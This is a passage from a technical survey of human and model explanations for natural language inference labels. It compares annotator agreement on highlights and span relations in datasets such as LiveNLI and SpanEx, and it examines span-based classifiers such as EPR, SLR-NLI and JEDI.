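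The long hypothesis highlights for syntactic explanations are better evidence, because workers explaining entailment did not have to highlight any words in the hypothesis. They probably highlighted many because no single word determines the label when one sentence rephrases another.

### Annotators who choose the label themselves

The e-SNLI workers had to justify a label that someone else had chosen. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset in which annotators explain their own labels. It has 1,415 explanations for 122 pairs, with at least ten annotations per pair. The pairs come from MNLI, a corpus with more varied language than photo captions, and earlier annotators had disagreed on 110 of them. The 48 LiveNLI annotators chose one or more labels for a pair, wrote a reason, and then marked the words in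 either sentence that were most important to that reason.

In 16 of the 122 pairs, people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the premise is about winter and the hypothesis is about summer. Another chose contradiction because a person who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third chose neutral because the same person might also complain about the summer heat. Highlighting "winter" and "summer" would fit all three answers.

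The 13 per cent rate is far below the 61.2 per cent in *LiTEx*, even though LiveNLI has more explanations per pair and mostly uses pairs that people disagree about. The counting method probably explains much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues counted two explanations as different only if the explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, so a change from semantic to syntactic wording would not count.

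Highlights can reveal a difference in focus. In another LiveNLI pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following due to his position. Some annotators considered whether the following was very large, and others considered whether his position on air strikes was the reason for it. Highlighting "very large" or "due to" would show which question an annotator considered. A difference in assumptions is harder to mark because the assumption may not correspond to any words. In the winter pair, for example, no word shows whether the two sentences are about the same season.

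The clearest case is in the first version of the LiveNLI paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*. The premise mentions a metaphor that a master manipulator devised, and the hypothesis is "The simile was created by the manipulator." Three annotators marked the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", but each chose a different label. The one who chose entailment thought all metaphors are similes. The one who chose contradiction thought a simile is a different type of speech. The third also distinguished metaphors from similes but chose neutral because the manipulator could have created both.

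Jiang and colleagues conclude that the label depends "crucially on the relationship between the words". Their example supports this for entailment, since only the annotator who chose that label believed that a metaphor is a kind of simile. Naming the relationship would not fully separate neutral from contradiction, because the annotators who chose those labels both thought that metaphors and similes were different things. They disagreed about whether the two sentences had to describe the same figure of speech, so an explanation would also have to state what it assumes about that.

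*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *LiTEx*, compared annotators' agreement on labels, types of reason and wording. It used LiveNLI and VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators explained their labels and later judged one another's explanations. In VariErr, groups of annotators who agreed more often on labels also agreed more on types of reason. This relationship was weaker in LiveNLI. Agreement on a label is therefore some evidence that people reasoned alike, but it is not reliable.

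### Agreement on which words to mark

Two studies measured agreement on highlights and got very different results, largely because they gave annotators different tasks.

For LiveNLI, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much annotators agreed on which words to mark. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average was 0.22, and it was only slightly higher among annotators who had chosen the same label, at 0.25 to 0.31 depending on the label. For one pair, every annotator chose entailment, but alpha was 0.08. The premise is that wrecks cause fan excitement, and the hypothesis is that a cause for fan excitement can be wrecks. The hypothesis merely rearranges the premise, so there is no obvious word to mark. Agreement was better when the sentences had parallel structures and differed in a few words. For example, alpha was 0.43 for a pair with "metaphor"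 in one sentence and "simile" in the other.

Some of the disagreement may come from the software, which let LiveNLI annotators mark long stretches of text by dragging the cursor. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* cites research by Sullivan and colleagues in which people agreed more when they had to click each word. Even so, Sullivan and colleagues found an alpha of only about 0.3 for highlights on a task where people almost always agreed about the label.

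An appendix to *LiTEx* has figures for e-SNLI itself. Two annotators received 201 items with the label and an e-SNLI worker's written reason, and marked the words that supported this reason. The measure was intersection over union, the number of words that both people marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The short and long highlights suggested above for the truck pair share three of eight words, for a score of 0.375. The two *LiTEx* annotators scored 0.889 against each other, and 0.659 and 0.712 against the original e-SNLI highlights.

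| | e-SNLI | LiveNLI | *LiTEx* agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the label | SNLI annotators | The person highlighting | SNLI annotators |
| Order of work | Marks, then reason | Reason, then marks | Marks for another person's reason |
| Limits on marks | Different for each label | None based on the label | Same as e-SNLI |
| Agreement | IoU of 0.659 and 0.712 with the *LiTEx* annotators | Alpha of 0.22 | IoU of 0.889 |

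The two measures are not directly comparable, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and intersection over union does not. The e-SNLI rules also make overlap more likely in neutral pairs, because both annotators can highlight words only in the hypothesis, which is usually short.

Two people can find the same words once they know the reason, as the high score of 0.889 shows, but they might not mark the same words if they had only the sentences and the label. The scores against the original highlights may be lower partly because the later annotators started from the finished explanation, whereas an e-SNLI worker marked words first and could then write about something else. Given the explanation about cold weather in Alaska, the later annotators would probably have marked "Alaska".

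The appendix gives a similar explanation for the lower scores, but it wrongly says that the e-SNLI workers provided the labels as well as the highlights. The workers were given the labels. Comparing the original workers' three sets of highlights for each validation and test pair would directly measure how consistently people highlight under the e-SNLI procedure.

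## Annotating pairs of spans and the relation between them

Annotators can supply much of what a highlight leaves out by recording which spans correspond and how they are related. For SpanEx, Ray Choudhury and colleagues had three professional annotators do this for each of 7,071 instances. Of these, 3,865 are sentence pairs from SNLI and 3,206 come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sentences serve as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and FEVER's labels (supports, refutes and not enough information) correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. As in e-SNLI, the annotators knew the label before they started.

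### Large spans, then small ones

The annotators first looked for the largest spans they could match. A large span had to make sense by itself, be shorter than the whole sentence, and have a named relation to a span in the other text. They could see each sentence divided into grammatical phrases but did not have to follow those divisions. They then looked inside each pair for the smallest spans that were still related.

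Suppose the premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis is "Two men are walking", and the label is contradiction.

| Size | Premise span | Hypothesis span | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | "Two women" | "Two men" | Antonym |
| Large | "are running" | "are walking" | Antonym |
| Small | "women" | "men" | Antonym |
| Small | "running" | "walking" | Antonym |

A highlight could mark the same words, but the SpanEx record also separates two reasons for the contradiction, one about who the people are and one about what they are doing.

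Software then added pairs of identical words as synonyms, except where both spans contained only very common words such as "are". It also listed as unaligned any span that an annotator had not used.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues say that annotators could skip identical spans, whether small or large, but the guidelines in their appendix require annotators to record identical large spans. The counts fit the guidelines better. In SNLI, annotators recorded 8,408 synonym pairs of large spans and the software added 1,866. For small spans, annotators recorded 2,719 and the software added 17,872. Many of the large synonym pairs are therefore probably exact repetitions, which are easy to agree on.

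Whether a span is unaligned can depend on the size of the spans being marked. In the truck pair, "A man in an orange vest" and "A man" would form a pair of large spans, with the more general span in the hypothesis. The guidelines tell annotators to ignore such extra details when they mark small spans, so "in an orange vest" would be unaligned. The same happens in hypotheses, and the annotations don't show whether an annotator skipped a span or the span has no counterpart. In SNLI, 75 per cent of large unaligned hypothesis spans are in neutral pairs, as expected if they contain unsupported information. Only 33 per cent of small ones are, which is no more than the share of neutral pairs in the data.

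The guidelines are also awkward for spans that each contain a detail missing from the other, such as "a man in a hat" and "a man with a beard". Annotators mark each span as a hypernym of the other, which taken literally would make the spans equivalent, although neither entails the other. A program that reads the relations would need to treat this combination as a special case.

### The relations each label allows

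The label determined which relations an annotator had to record and which they could not use.

| Label | Required | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A synonym or a more specific premise span for every part of the hypothesis | Antonyms, and hypernyms in the premise |
| Neutral | At least one hypernym in the premise or one unaligned span in the hypothesis | Antonyms |
| Contradiction | At least one antonym | None |

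Ray Choudhury and colleagues sent back annotations that broke these rules to be corrected. In the SNLI test data, no entailment pair has an antonym or a hypernym in the premise, and no neutral pair has an antonym. The rules suit plain affirmative sentences, but negation can reverse the effect of a hypernym.

The scheme clearly improves on the e-SNLI rules for neutral pairs. In the pair about a woman and a laughing child, a SpanEx annotator could record that "woman" is a hypernym of "mother" and "child" a hypernym of "daughter", whereas the e-SNLI worker could mark only the hypothesis words.

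### Agreement on the spans and on the relation

Ray Choudhury and colleagues measured agreement on the choice of relation with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They found high agreement for small SNLI spans (0.86), but could calculate kappa only for pairs of spans that all three annotators had chosen.

| | Chosen by one annotator | By two | By all three | Kappa for the relation |
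|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, small spans | 4,046 | 2,560 | 831 | 0.86 |
| SNLI, large spans | 6,889 | 3,050 | 3,225 | 0.85 |
| FEVER, small spans | 2,396 | 972 | 589 | 0.92 |
| FEVER, large spans | 6,715 | 2,743 | 4,730 | 0.71 |

The 0.86 therefore applies to 11 per cent of the small span pairs in SNLI. More than half of the pairs came from only one annotator. Three people who pick the same two words probably find the connection obvious, so they are also likely to label it the same way. Agreement on less obvious pairs could be much lower.

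The share of pairs that all three annotators chose also varies a lot between relations.

| Relation in SNLI | Small pairs chosen by all three | Large pairs chosen by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 354 of 1,655 (21%) | 1,648 of 4,297 (38%) |
| Antonym | 329 of 2,550 (13%) | 420 of 3,004 (14%) |
| Hypernym in the hypothesis | 125 of 1,921 (7%) | 978 of 3,830 (26%) |
| Hypernym in the premise | 23 of 1,311 (2%) | 179 of 2,033 (9%) |

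The kappa of 0.86 was computed on 831 small pairs, 82 per cent of which are synonyms or antonyms. Only 23 pairs have a hypernym in the premise, the main relation for explaining neutral labels, so the high kappa is almost no evidence about whether people agree on this relation.

Some of the disagreement about spans is trivial. An exact comparison counts "two women" and "women" as different spans, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues also used a relaxed comparison, in which two annotations match if their premise spans share at least one word and their hypothesis spans do too. For large SNLI spans, the number of pairs marked by only one annotator then falls from 6,889 to 989, and all three annotators share 65 per cent of the pairs. Annotators therefore mostly agree on roughly which parts of the sentences correspond.

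The relaxed comparison makes less difference for small spans, most of which are single words. All three annotators still share only 20 per cent of the pairs, and kappa for the relation falls from 0.86 to 0.69. The relaxed comparison itself causes some of this fall. "Dog" in the premise is a synonym of "dog" in the hypothesis, but "brown dog" is more specific than "dog". Two annotators who recorded these relations would both be right, but the relaxed comparison would count them as disagreeing.

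### How much the label contributes

Annotators agree more easily when they know the label. If the LiveNLI annotators who disagreed about "metaphor" and "simile" had all received the label entailment, the SpanEx rules would have left them only two relations for these words, synonym and hypernym in the hypothesis. An annotator who thought metaphors and similes were different could not have recorded that opinion.

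A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two annotators know the label but ignore the words, and they choose relations at random in the proportions found under that label among small SNLI spans. They would choose the same relation 55.7 per cent of the time. If they did not know the label either and used the overall proportions, they would match 27.3 per cent of the time. Kappa treats only the second figure as chance, so the annotators who knew the label would score

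$$\kappa=\frac{0.557-0.273}{1-0.273}\approx 0.39$$

without having read either sentence.

The actual score of 0.86 is much higher, so the annotators clearly used the words. The calculation also overstates the effect of the rules, because contradictory sentences would contain many antonyms even if no rule required them. Still, part of the agreement may come from the label, and hiding the label from some annotators would show how much.

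### Complementary reasons

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that annotators often agree but also offer complementary reasons, which together explain a label more fully than one person's annotations do. They think this is especially true of small spans.

This is plausible for contradictions, because one pair of antonyms is enough. If one annotator recorded only "women" and "men" and another recorded only "running" and "walking", each would have given a sufficient reason. One hypernym in the premise can also be enough for a neutral label. Of the 4,046 small SNLI pairs that only one annotator chose, 2,332 (58 per cent) are antonyms or have the hypernym in the premise, so they could be alternative reasons.

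The other 1,714 are synonyms or hypernyms in the hypothesis. A single one rarely justifies a label, because entailment requires support for every part of the hypothesis. If only one annotator recorded that "leans over" entails "touching", the others may have overlooked the pair or thought that the relation held only between the larger phrases, but they did not have a different reason for the label. Combining the three records would still be useful for filling such gaps.

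*LiTEx* found more than one type of reason in the written explanations for most of its e-SNLI pairs, which supports the general idea that a pair can have more than one explanation. But we can't tell alternative reasons from omissions and mistakes using the SpanEx counts alone. To do that, annotators would have to judge one another's span pairs, as the VariErr annotators did with written explanations.

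### Phrases labelled by researchers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, made a smaller set of annotations to evaluate a classifier they had built. They considered the e-SNLI highlights unsuitable because they were incomplete and omitted logical relationships. Their annotators matched phrases across the two sentences and gave each match one of the three NLI labels. For example, "several men" in the premise contradicts "one man" in the hypothesis, while "pull in a fishing net" entails "holding the net". Annotators continued until they had either matched every phrase or marked it as unaligned.

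Three researchers from the laboratory annotated 100 randomly chosen SNLI pairs, and could again see the sentence label. Wu and colleagues did not use Mechanical Turk because people unfamiliar with NLI had agreed poorly in a preliminary study. The results therefore show what specialists can agree on, and ordinary readers might not recognise the same relations.

To measure agreement, Wu and colleagues treated one annotator's work as correct and scored another's against it. For entailment, precision is the share of the second annotator's entailment words that the first had also put in that category. They calculated it separately for the premise and the hypothesis and combined the two results:

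$$P_E=\sqrt{P_E^{(P)}\,P_E^{(H)}}$$

Recall, $R_E$, is the share of the first annotator's words that the second also found, combined in the same way. The F-score is $2P_ER_E/(P_E+R_E)$, averaged over all pairs of annotators. If two annotators share no words in one of the sentences, the square root is zero and so is their score, however well they agree on the other sentence.

| Category | SNLI | MNLI |
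|---|---|---|
| Entailment between phrases | 84.71 | 85.15 |
| Contradiction between phrases | 71.01 | 73.44 |
| Neutral phrase pairs | 55.12 | Not scored |
| Unaligned in the premise | 82.46 | 73.18 |
| Unaligned in the hypothesis | 61.80 | 46.31 |

These scores fall when annotators choose different words as well as when they choose different relations, so they capture more of the disagreement than a kappa calculated only on shared spans. However, they are not corrected for chance and do not directly measure agreement on the pairing. If both annotators put "two women", "two men", "running" and "walking" under contradiction, they would score 100 even if one of them had paired "two women" with "walking".

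The scores are lowest for neutral phrase pairs and unaligned hypothesis phrases, the two categories that can explain a neutral label. One likely reason is that the boundary between them is unclear. If the premise has people "looking at black and white photos" and the hypothesis has them "admiring the old photographs", two annotators could notice the same unsupported details but mark them differently. One could pair the phrases as neutral, while the other could pair only the photographs and leave "admiring" and "old" unaligned.

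The problem was worse in MNLI, where Wu and colleagues dropped the neutral category because agreement was low. In one neutral MNLI pair, the premise is "If you still want to join, it might be worked", and the hypothesis is "your membership is the only way that this could work". The sentences are about the same topic, but few phrases in one correspond clearly to phrases in the other.

SpanEx has a similar weakness, since its annotators were least likely to agree unanimously on hypernyms in the premise. Naming the relation therefore helps least with neutral labels, which are also the labels that highlights explain worst.

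### Earlier alignments with named relations

Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe SpanEx as the first dataset in which people explain labels by connecting phrases and naming the type of each connection. Most of that description also fits an earlier task, interpretable semantic textual similarity, which was part of SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing programs, in 2015 and 2016. The ordinary semantic textual similarity task is to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. The interpretable version also requires reasons, given as matched phrases with named relations.

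*Why do you say they are similar?* (Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the scheme with two headlines about road accidents in Pakistan, one reporting 12 deaths and the other 10.

| First headline | Second headline | Relation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | "10" | Similar | 4 |
| "killed" | "killed" | Equivalent | 5 |
| "in bus accident" | "in road accident" | First is more specific | 4 |
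| "in Pakistan" | "in NW Pakistan" | Second is more specific | 4 |

The remaining relations are "opposite" and "related", and phrases without a counterpart stay unaligned. The 2015 data contain 1,506 pairs of headlines or image captions, with 4,077 aligned phrase pairs. *SemEval-2016 Task 2* (Agirre, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2016) re-annotated these data and added more headlines and captions, along with 677 pairs of students' and teachers' answers about electronics. It also allowed one phrase to match several others, which the 2015 rules did not.

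The order of work differed from SpanEx's. SemEval's *Interpretable STS Annotation Guidelines* told annotators to divide each sentence into phrases before reading the other. They then matched the phrases, starting with the clearest matches, and gave each match a similarity score and a relation. The procedure included no overall verdict on the sentence pair for the relations to justify.

These data therefore offer some evidence of how well people agree without a label to guide them. On 20 sentence pairs, two annotators agreed on both the match and the relation with an F-score of 0.77 for headlines and 0.81 for captions. These scores are encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and 58 per cent of the matches in the full dataset are equivalences, many of them probably exact repetitions. Only 22 of the 4,077 matches are opposites, so the scores are very little evidence of agreement on the relation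 that matters most for contradiction.

Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues also tested whether the relations help people judge similarity. They converted the relations into sentences such as "'in Pakistan' is a bit more general than 'in NW Pakistan' in this context". Four native English speakers rated the similarity of 48 headline pairs, some of them with these explanations. Their ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.83 without explanations and 0.90 with explanations based on the human annotations. However, the explanations began with an overall judgement such as "They are very similar", which participants could have copied. Participants also always rated the pairs without explanations first, so practice may have helped them with the later ones.

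The SemEval relations are close to those in SpanEx but less suitable for NLI. If the two headlines were about the same accident, the numbers 12 and 10 would make them contradictory, and a SpanEx annotator would mark the numbers as antonyms. In the SemEval scheme, the numbers are "similar", a relation that covers both pairs of phrases that could be true together and pairs that could not, so it often doesn't determine the NLI label.

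Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues describe an earlier project, by Chris Brockett in 2007, that linked words and phrases in RTE-2, the source of Abzianidze's Alzheimer's example. Annotators marked each link as sure or possible but did not name the relation. In *SEMILAR Corpus*, Rus (2012) announced a dataset with judgements of how the words in two texts are related and how the texts are related as a whole.

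SpanEx was therefore not the first dataset in which people explained a judgement about two texts by matching phrases and naming their relations. The SemEval data were earlier, as was the work of Wu and colleagues, whose annotations explain NLI labels specifically. Ray Choudhury and colleagues cite neither. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), two of whom also worked on SpanEx, later repeated a version of the claim in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They say that SNLI and FEVER are the only datasets with human annotations of interactive explanations, meaning explanations that connect parts of the input. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that SpanEx has thousands of instances, where Wu and colleagues have 100 from SNLI, and that its relations, unlike those in the SemEval data, have to account for an entailment label.

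## Classifiers that derive the label from decisions about spans

The SpanEx annotators started from a label and recorded relations that could account for it, whereas some classifiers first decide how each span relates to the other text and then calculate the label from those decisions. The label therefore depends on the explanation, which is not the case when someone adds a highlight afterwards. Many of these classifiers can learn from sentence labels alone, without annotated spans.

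### What a sentence label reveals about its spans

Most of these classifiers use some version of the following rule:

1. If any span of the hypothesis contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any span is neutral, the label is neutral.
3. Otherwise, the label is entailment.

*Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the premise is that a man in a black wetsuit is walking out of the water. The hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard". The premise entails every other span of the hypothesis but is neutral about the surfboard, so the label is neutral. If the hypothesis were about a woman, the label would be contradiction, even though the surfboard would still be unsupported.

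The rule lets a classifier learn about spans from sentence labels, because each label excludes some combinations of span decisions. Three spans with three possible decisions each have 27 combinations.

| Sentence label | What must be true of the spans | Combinations that fit, for three spans |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The premise entails all of them | 1 |
| Neutral | At least one is neutral and none contradicts | 7 |
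| Contradiction | At least one contradicts | 19 |

For $n$ spans, $1$ combination of span decisions produces the label entailment, $2^n-1$ produce neutral and $3^n-2^n$ produce contradiction. An entailment label therefore determines the decision for every span, while a contradiction label is compatible with most combinations.

Training on many pairs removes some of this uncertainty. Suppose the premise is "A man is running" and the hypothesis is "A man is asleep." The label, contradiction, does not show which span is responsible. But "a man" occurs in thousands of entailment pairs, where the premise must entail every span of the hypothesis. Training on those pairs teaches the classifier that "a man" in the premise entails "a man" in the hypothesis, which leaves "asleep" as the source of the contradiction.

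This process fails for spans that nearly always occur together. If "asleep" almost always came with "in bed", a classifier could treat either span as the contradiction and still get every label right.

### Explainable Phrasal Reasoning

Wu and colleagues trained their classifier, Explainable Phrasal Reasoning (EPR), on sentence labels. They used their phrase annotations, described in the previous section, only to test it.

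EPR first uses grammatical rules to divide both sentences into phrases. For example, "The woman is showing off her blue dog at the playground" becomes "The woman", "is showing off", "her blue dog" and "at the playground". EPR drops words with little content, such as "there is".

EPR then aligns the phrases. It uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to convert each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It aligns two phrases only if each is the other's closest match, so if two premise phrases are both closest to "the net", at most one of them can be aligned with it.

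A small neural network then estimates the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral for each aligned pair. It also gives probabilities for unaligned phrases, which EPR pairs with an empty placeholder. These phrases matter because an unaligned phrase in the hypothesis can make the label neutral.

Finally, EPR combines the probabilities into a label. The strict rule is unsuitable for training, because a small change in one probability usually leaves the label as it was and so gives the network no indication of how to improve. Wu and colleagues instead use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Let $E_k$, $C_k$ and $N_k$ be the three probabilities for pair $k$, where pairs $1$ to $K$ are aligned and pairs $K+1$ to $K'$ contain an unaligned phrase. The scores for the sentence are

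$$S_E=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K'}E_k\Big)^{1/K'},\qquad S_C=\max_{k\le K}C_k,\qquad S_N=\Big(\max_{k\le K'}N_k\Big)(1-S_C)$$

The entailment score is a geometric mean, so one low value can lower it sharply. The contradiction score is the highest contradiction probability of any aligned pair, because one contradiction is enough. It excludes unaligned phrases, since missing information can't contradict anything. The neutral score is high only if some phrase is neutral and no pair is contradictory.

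Suppose the premise is "Two boys are playing at the beach", the hypothesis is "The boys are asleep on the beach", and the network produces these probabilities:

| Aligned pair | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at the beach" and "on the beach" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "two boys" and "the boys" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "playing" and "asleep" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The scores are

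$$S_E=(0.9\times0.8\times0.1)^{1/3}\approx0.416,\qquad S_C=0.8,\qquad S_N=0.1\times(1-0.8)=0.02$$

Dividing the three scores by their sum, 1.236, gives about 65 per cent for contradiction, 34 per cent for entailment and 2 per cent for neutral.

Fuzzy logic normally uses the plain product for "and", which would give an entailment score of 0.072 here. Wu and colleagues found that such small scores made training difficult. The geometric mean avoids this but can depart from the strict rule when there are many phrases. Suppose nine of ten phrase pairs each have a 95 per cent probability of entailment, and the tenth has 80 per cent for neutral and 10 per cent for each of the other labels. The entailment score is then about 0.76 and the neutral score is 0.72, so EPR would choose entailment despite a clearly neutral phrase. SNLI sentences are usually too short for this to matter, but it might matter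 for longer texts.

### Better labels from worse phrase decisions

Wu and colleagues tested a version of EPR that represented each phrase using only its words, and another that added vectors that also contain information about the rest of the sentence. They also fine-tuned Sentence-BERT, which means they continued its training on the task. They measured sentence accuracy on SNLI and compared the phrase decisions with their human annotations. The mean F in the table is the average of the five F-scores from the previous section.

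| Information about each phrase | Fine-tuned | Sentence accuracy (%) | Mean F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | No | 76.33 | 58.98 |
| Phrase only | Yes | 79.36 | 59.93 |
| Phrase and sentence | No | 84.53 | 56.04 |
| Phrase and sentence | Yes | 87.56 | 56.32 |
| Human annotators | | | 71.02 |

The versions that predict labels best make worse decisions about phrases. The mean F understates the difference because two of the five scores it averages are for unaligned phrases, which depend only on the alignment step and so are the same for every version. Averaging only the other three scores widens the gap between the two fine-tuned versions from 3.6 points to 6.0.

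This is probably because information about the sentence lets the network skip the phrase-by-phrase comparison. It can predict the sentence label from the context and assign that label to every phrase. When Wu and colleagues aligned phrases at random, the version with sentence information and no fine-tuning still got 82.49 per cent of the sentence labels right, a loss of only two points, but its mean F fell to 38.18. The phrase-only version lost almost eight points of accuracy, so it depended much more on sensible alignments. High sentence accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the phrase decisions make sense, even when the label is calculated from them.

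The scores for individual relations fit the count of possible combinations above. The phrase-only version without fine-tuning scored 83.11 for entailment between phrases, close to the human score of 84.71. For contradiction, it scored 38.73 and people scored 71.01. GPT-3, which learned the task from two worked examples instead of sentence labels, had a much lower mean F (42.24) but scored 58.00 for contradiction, higher than any version of EPR. We would expect this if sentence labels are a poor guide to which phrase contradicts the premise.

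Phrase decisions can still be useful when the label is in doubt. In one SNLI pair labeled entailment, EPR predicted neutral because people who look at photographs may not admire them, and black and white photographs may not be old. Wu and colleagues think EPR was right and the SNLI label was wrong. A reader who disagrees can focus on whether looking implies admiring.

### Hypothesis spans and the whole premise

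Stacey and colleagues lost much less accuracy with a classifier called SLR-NLI (Span Logical Reasoning). It divides only the hypothesis into spans, with a break after each noun phrase, and compares each span with the whole premise instead of aligning phrases. Because some meanings depend on several spans together, it also evaluates combinations of up to three neighbouring spans. The language model BERT processes the premise with one span at a time, while the rest of the hypothesis is hidden.

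Two detectors, one for contradiction and one for neutral information, then give each span a value between 0 and 1. Their training targets follow from the sentence label.

| Sentence label | Target for the contradiction detector | Target for the neutral detector |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 1 | None |

Contradiction pairs provide no target for the neutral detector because they may or may not contain neutral spans as well. If $a_i$ is a detector's value for span $i$ and $y$ is its target, the error for the pair is

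$$(\max_i a_i-y)^2$$

In the surfboard pair, the neutral detector's target is 1. If its highest value is 0.6, for "carrying a surfboard", the error is $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$, and training raises that value. In an entailment pair, the target is 0, so training lowers the highest value until the values for all spans are close to 0. A second error term, based on a weighted combination of all the spans, helps during training but is not used in testing. At test time, a value above 0.5 counts as a detection, and the three-part rule gives the label.

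SLR-NLI got 90.33 per cent of SNLI labels right, compared with 90.77 per cent for an ordinary BERT classifier that reads both sentences in full. Basing the label on spans therefore lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Stacey and colleagues also trained a version on the e-SNLI highlights. If the highlighted words in a hypothesis were consecutive, they used the sentence label as the training target for every span that contained all of them. They did not use highlights with gaps, because those did not reliably match the right label for a span. This rule would have excluded the highlights on "mother" and "daughter" in the earlier pair about a woman and a laughing child.

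Highlights raised sentence accuracy slightly, to 90.49 per cent. Accuracy on individual spans rose from 84.75 to 88.29 per cent, but most of this gain was possible without highlights. Hiding the longer spans in a tenth of the training examples forced the detectors to use short ones, and this alone raised span accuracy to 87.91 per cent.

Span accuracy is also a lenient measure. Stacey and colleagues tested only spans that contained a complete human highlight, and counted a decision as correct if it matched the sentence label. If a classifier labelled "a man", "in a wetsuit" and "carrying a surfboard" as neutral, the first two decisions would be wrong, but they would not lower the score if the annotator had marked only "carrying a surfboard". A classifier that gave every span the sentence label would do very well. The F-scores for EPR penalise such errors, so the two sets of results are not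 comparable.

SLR-NLI's output is close to a highlight in the hypothesis with a label attached. This works well for neutral pairs, because the premise has no words that correspond to the surfboard. It is less informative for contradictions. If the man is asleep in the hypothesis, SLR-NLI can identify "asleep" as the contradiction but not the premise span it conflicts with. It doesn't pair spans, so it never produces a span relation. Its advantage over a human highlight is that the marked spans determine the model's label.

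Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each decision about a span is as opaque as the output of any other neural network, and that shallow associations may still influence it. SLR-NLI sometimes treated a person of unspecified gender as a man, as when the premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player. It also wrongly labeled the earlier pair about cracks in a church ceiling as a contradiction. The output shows which span led to the mistake but not why the detector responded to it.

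Small spans are also little help when the error is in how words fit together. HANS, a test set from 2019, has hypotheses that reuse the premise's words, such as "the doctor paid the actor" after a premise in which the actor paid the doctor. When trained on only 1,000 SNLI pairs, SLR-NLI and ordinary BERT both scored about 50 per cent on HANS, no better than guessing.

### Spans of the premise

EPR (2021) and SLR-NLI (2022) were designed for short sentences. Many later systems use ANLI, a harder dataset with premises several sentences long and hypotheses that people wrote to fool language models.

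*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) divides the premise instead of the hypothesis for such passages. Its classifier, JEDI, looks for spans of the premise that each express one fact and compares each span with the whole hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the *Ottawa Sun* newspaper in the late nineties, and the relevant span of the premise dates the acquisition to 1988.

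The rule is different when the premise is divided into spans. If any span contradicts the hypothesis, the label is still contradiction. Otherwise, the label is entailment if at least one span entails the hypothesis, and neutral if none does. Neutral spans do not prevent entailment, because most facts in a passage are irrelevant to the hypothesis.

JEDI learns its spans from marked examples as well as sentence labels. To make highlights by machine, Popovič and Färber gave a language model the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and had it mark the words in the premise that decided the label. For other facts in the premise, they located the spans that matched statements GPT-3.5 had generated for an earlier project.

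| System | Accuracy on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 68.1 |
| Rule applied to facts written by GPT-3.5 | 67.7 |
| Classifier trained to mark individual words | 65.8 |
| JEDI | 65.6 |
| SLR-NLI | 64.1 |

The comparison most relevant to highlights is with the word-marking classifier, which learned from the same machine-made highlights as JEDI and derived its label from the words it marked. It was as accurate as JEDI on ANLI, but on HANS it scored 33.0 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for JEDI. Marking individual words apparently encouraged reliance on words shared by the two texts much more than classifying whole spans did.

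However, the spans have less influence on JEDI's label than the rule suggests. JEDI first predicts a label from both texts as a whole. If this prediction is neutral, it gives no spans. Otherwise, it keeps the prediction if at least one span supports it and changes it to neutral if none does. The spans can therefore change a label only to neutral. Without the initial prediction, accuracy on ANLI falls to 59.7 per cent. The score on HANS falls only to 73.3 per cent, so the spans seem to account for most of the advantage over the word-marking classifier.

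JEDI also computes its span vectors after processing both texts in full, so a decision about the 1988 acquisition could depend on words elsewhere in the passage, just as EPR's phrase decisions could depend on the rest of the sentence. Popovič and Färber call the predictions faithful because a reader can trace each one to a span, but this doesn't show that the words in the span caused the prediction.

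### The strict rule and newer language models

Several recent projects divide the hypothesis into short statements instead of spans. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tests the three-part rule on such statements. The rule rarely matters on SNLI, because 89.2 per cent of test hypotheses contain only one fact. The results for the 149 hypotheses with three facts are more informative.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share of entailment pairs recognised (%) |
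|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 77.85 | 20.69 |
| Sum of the probabilities | 82.55 | 44.83 |
| Whole hypothesis at once | 89.26 | 68.97 |

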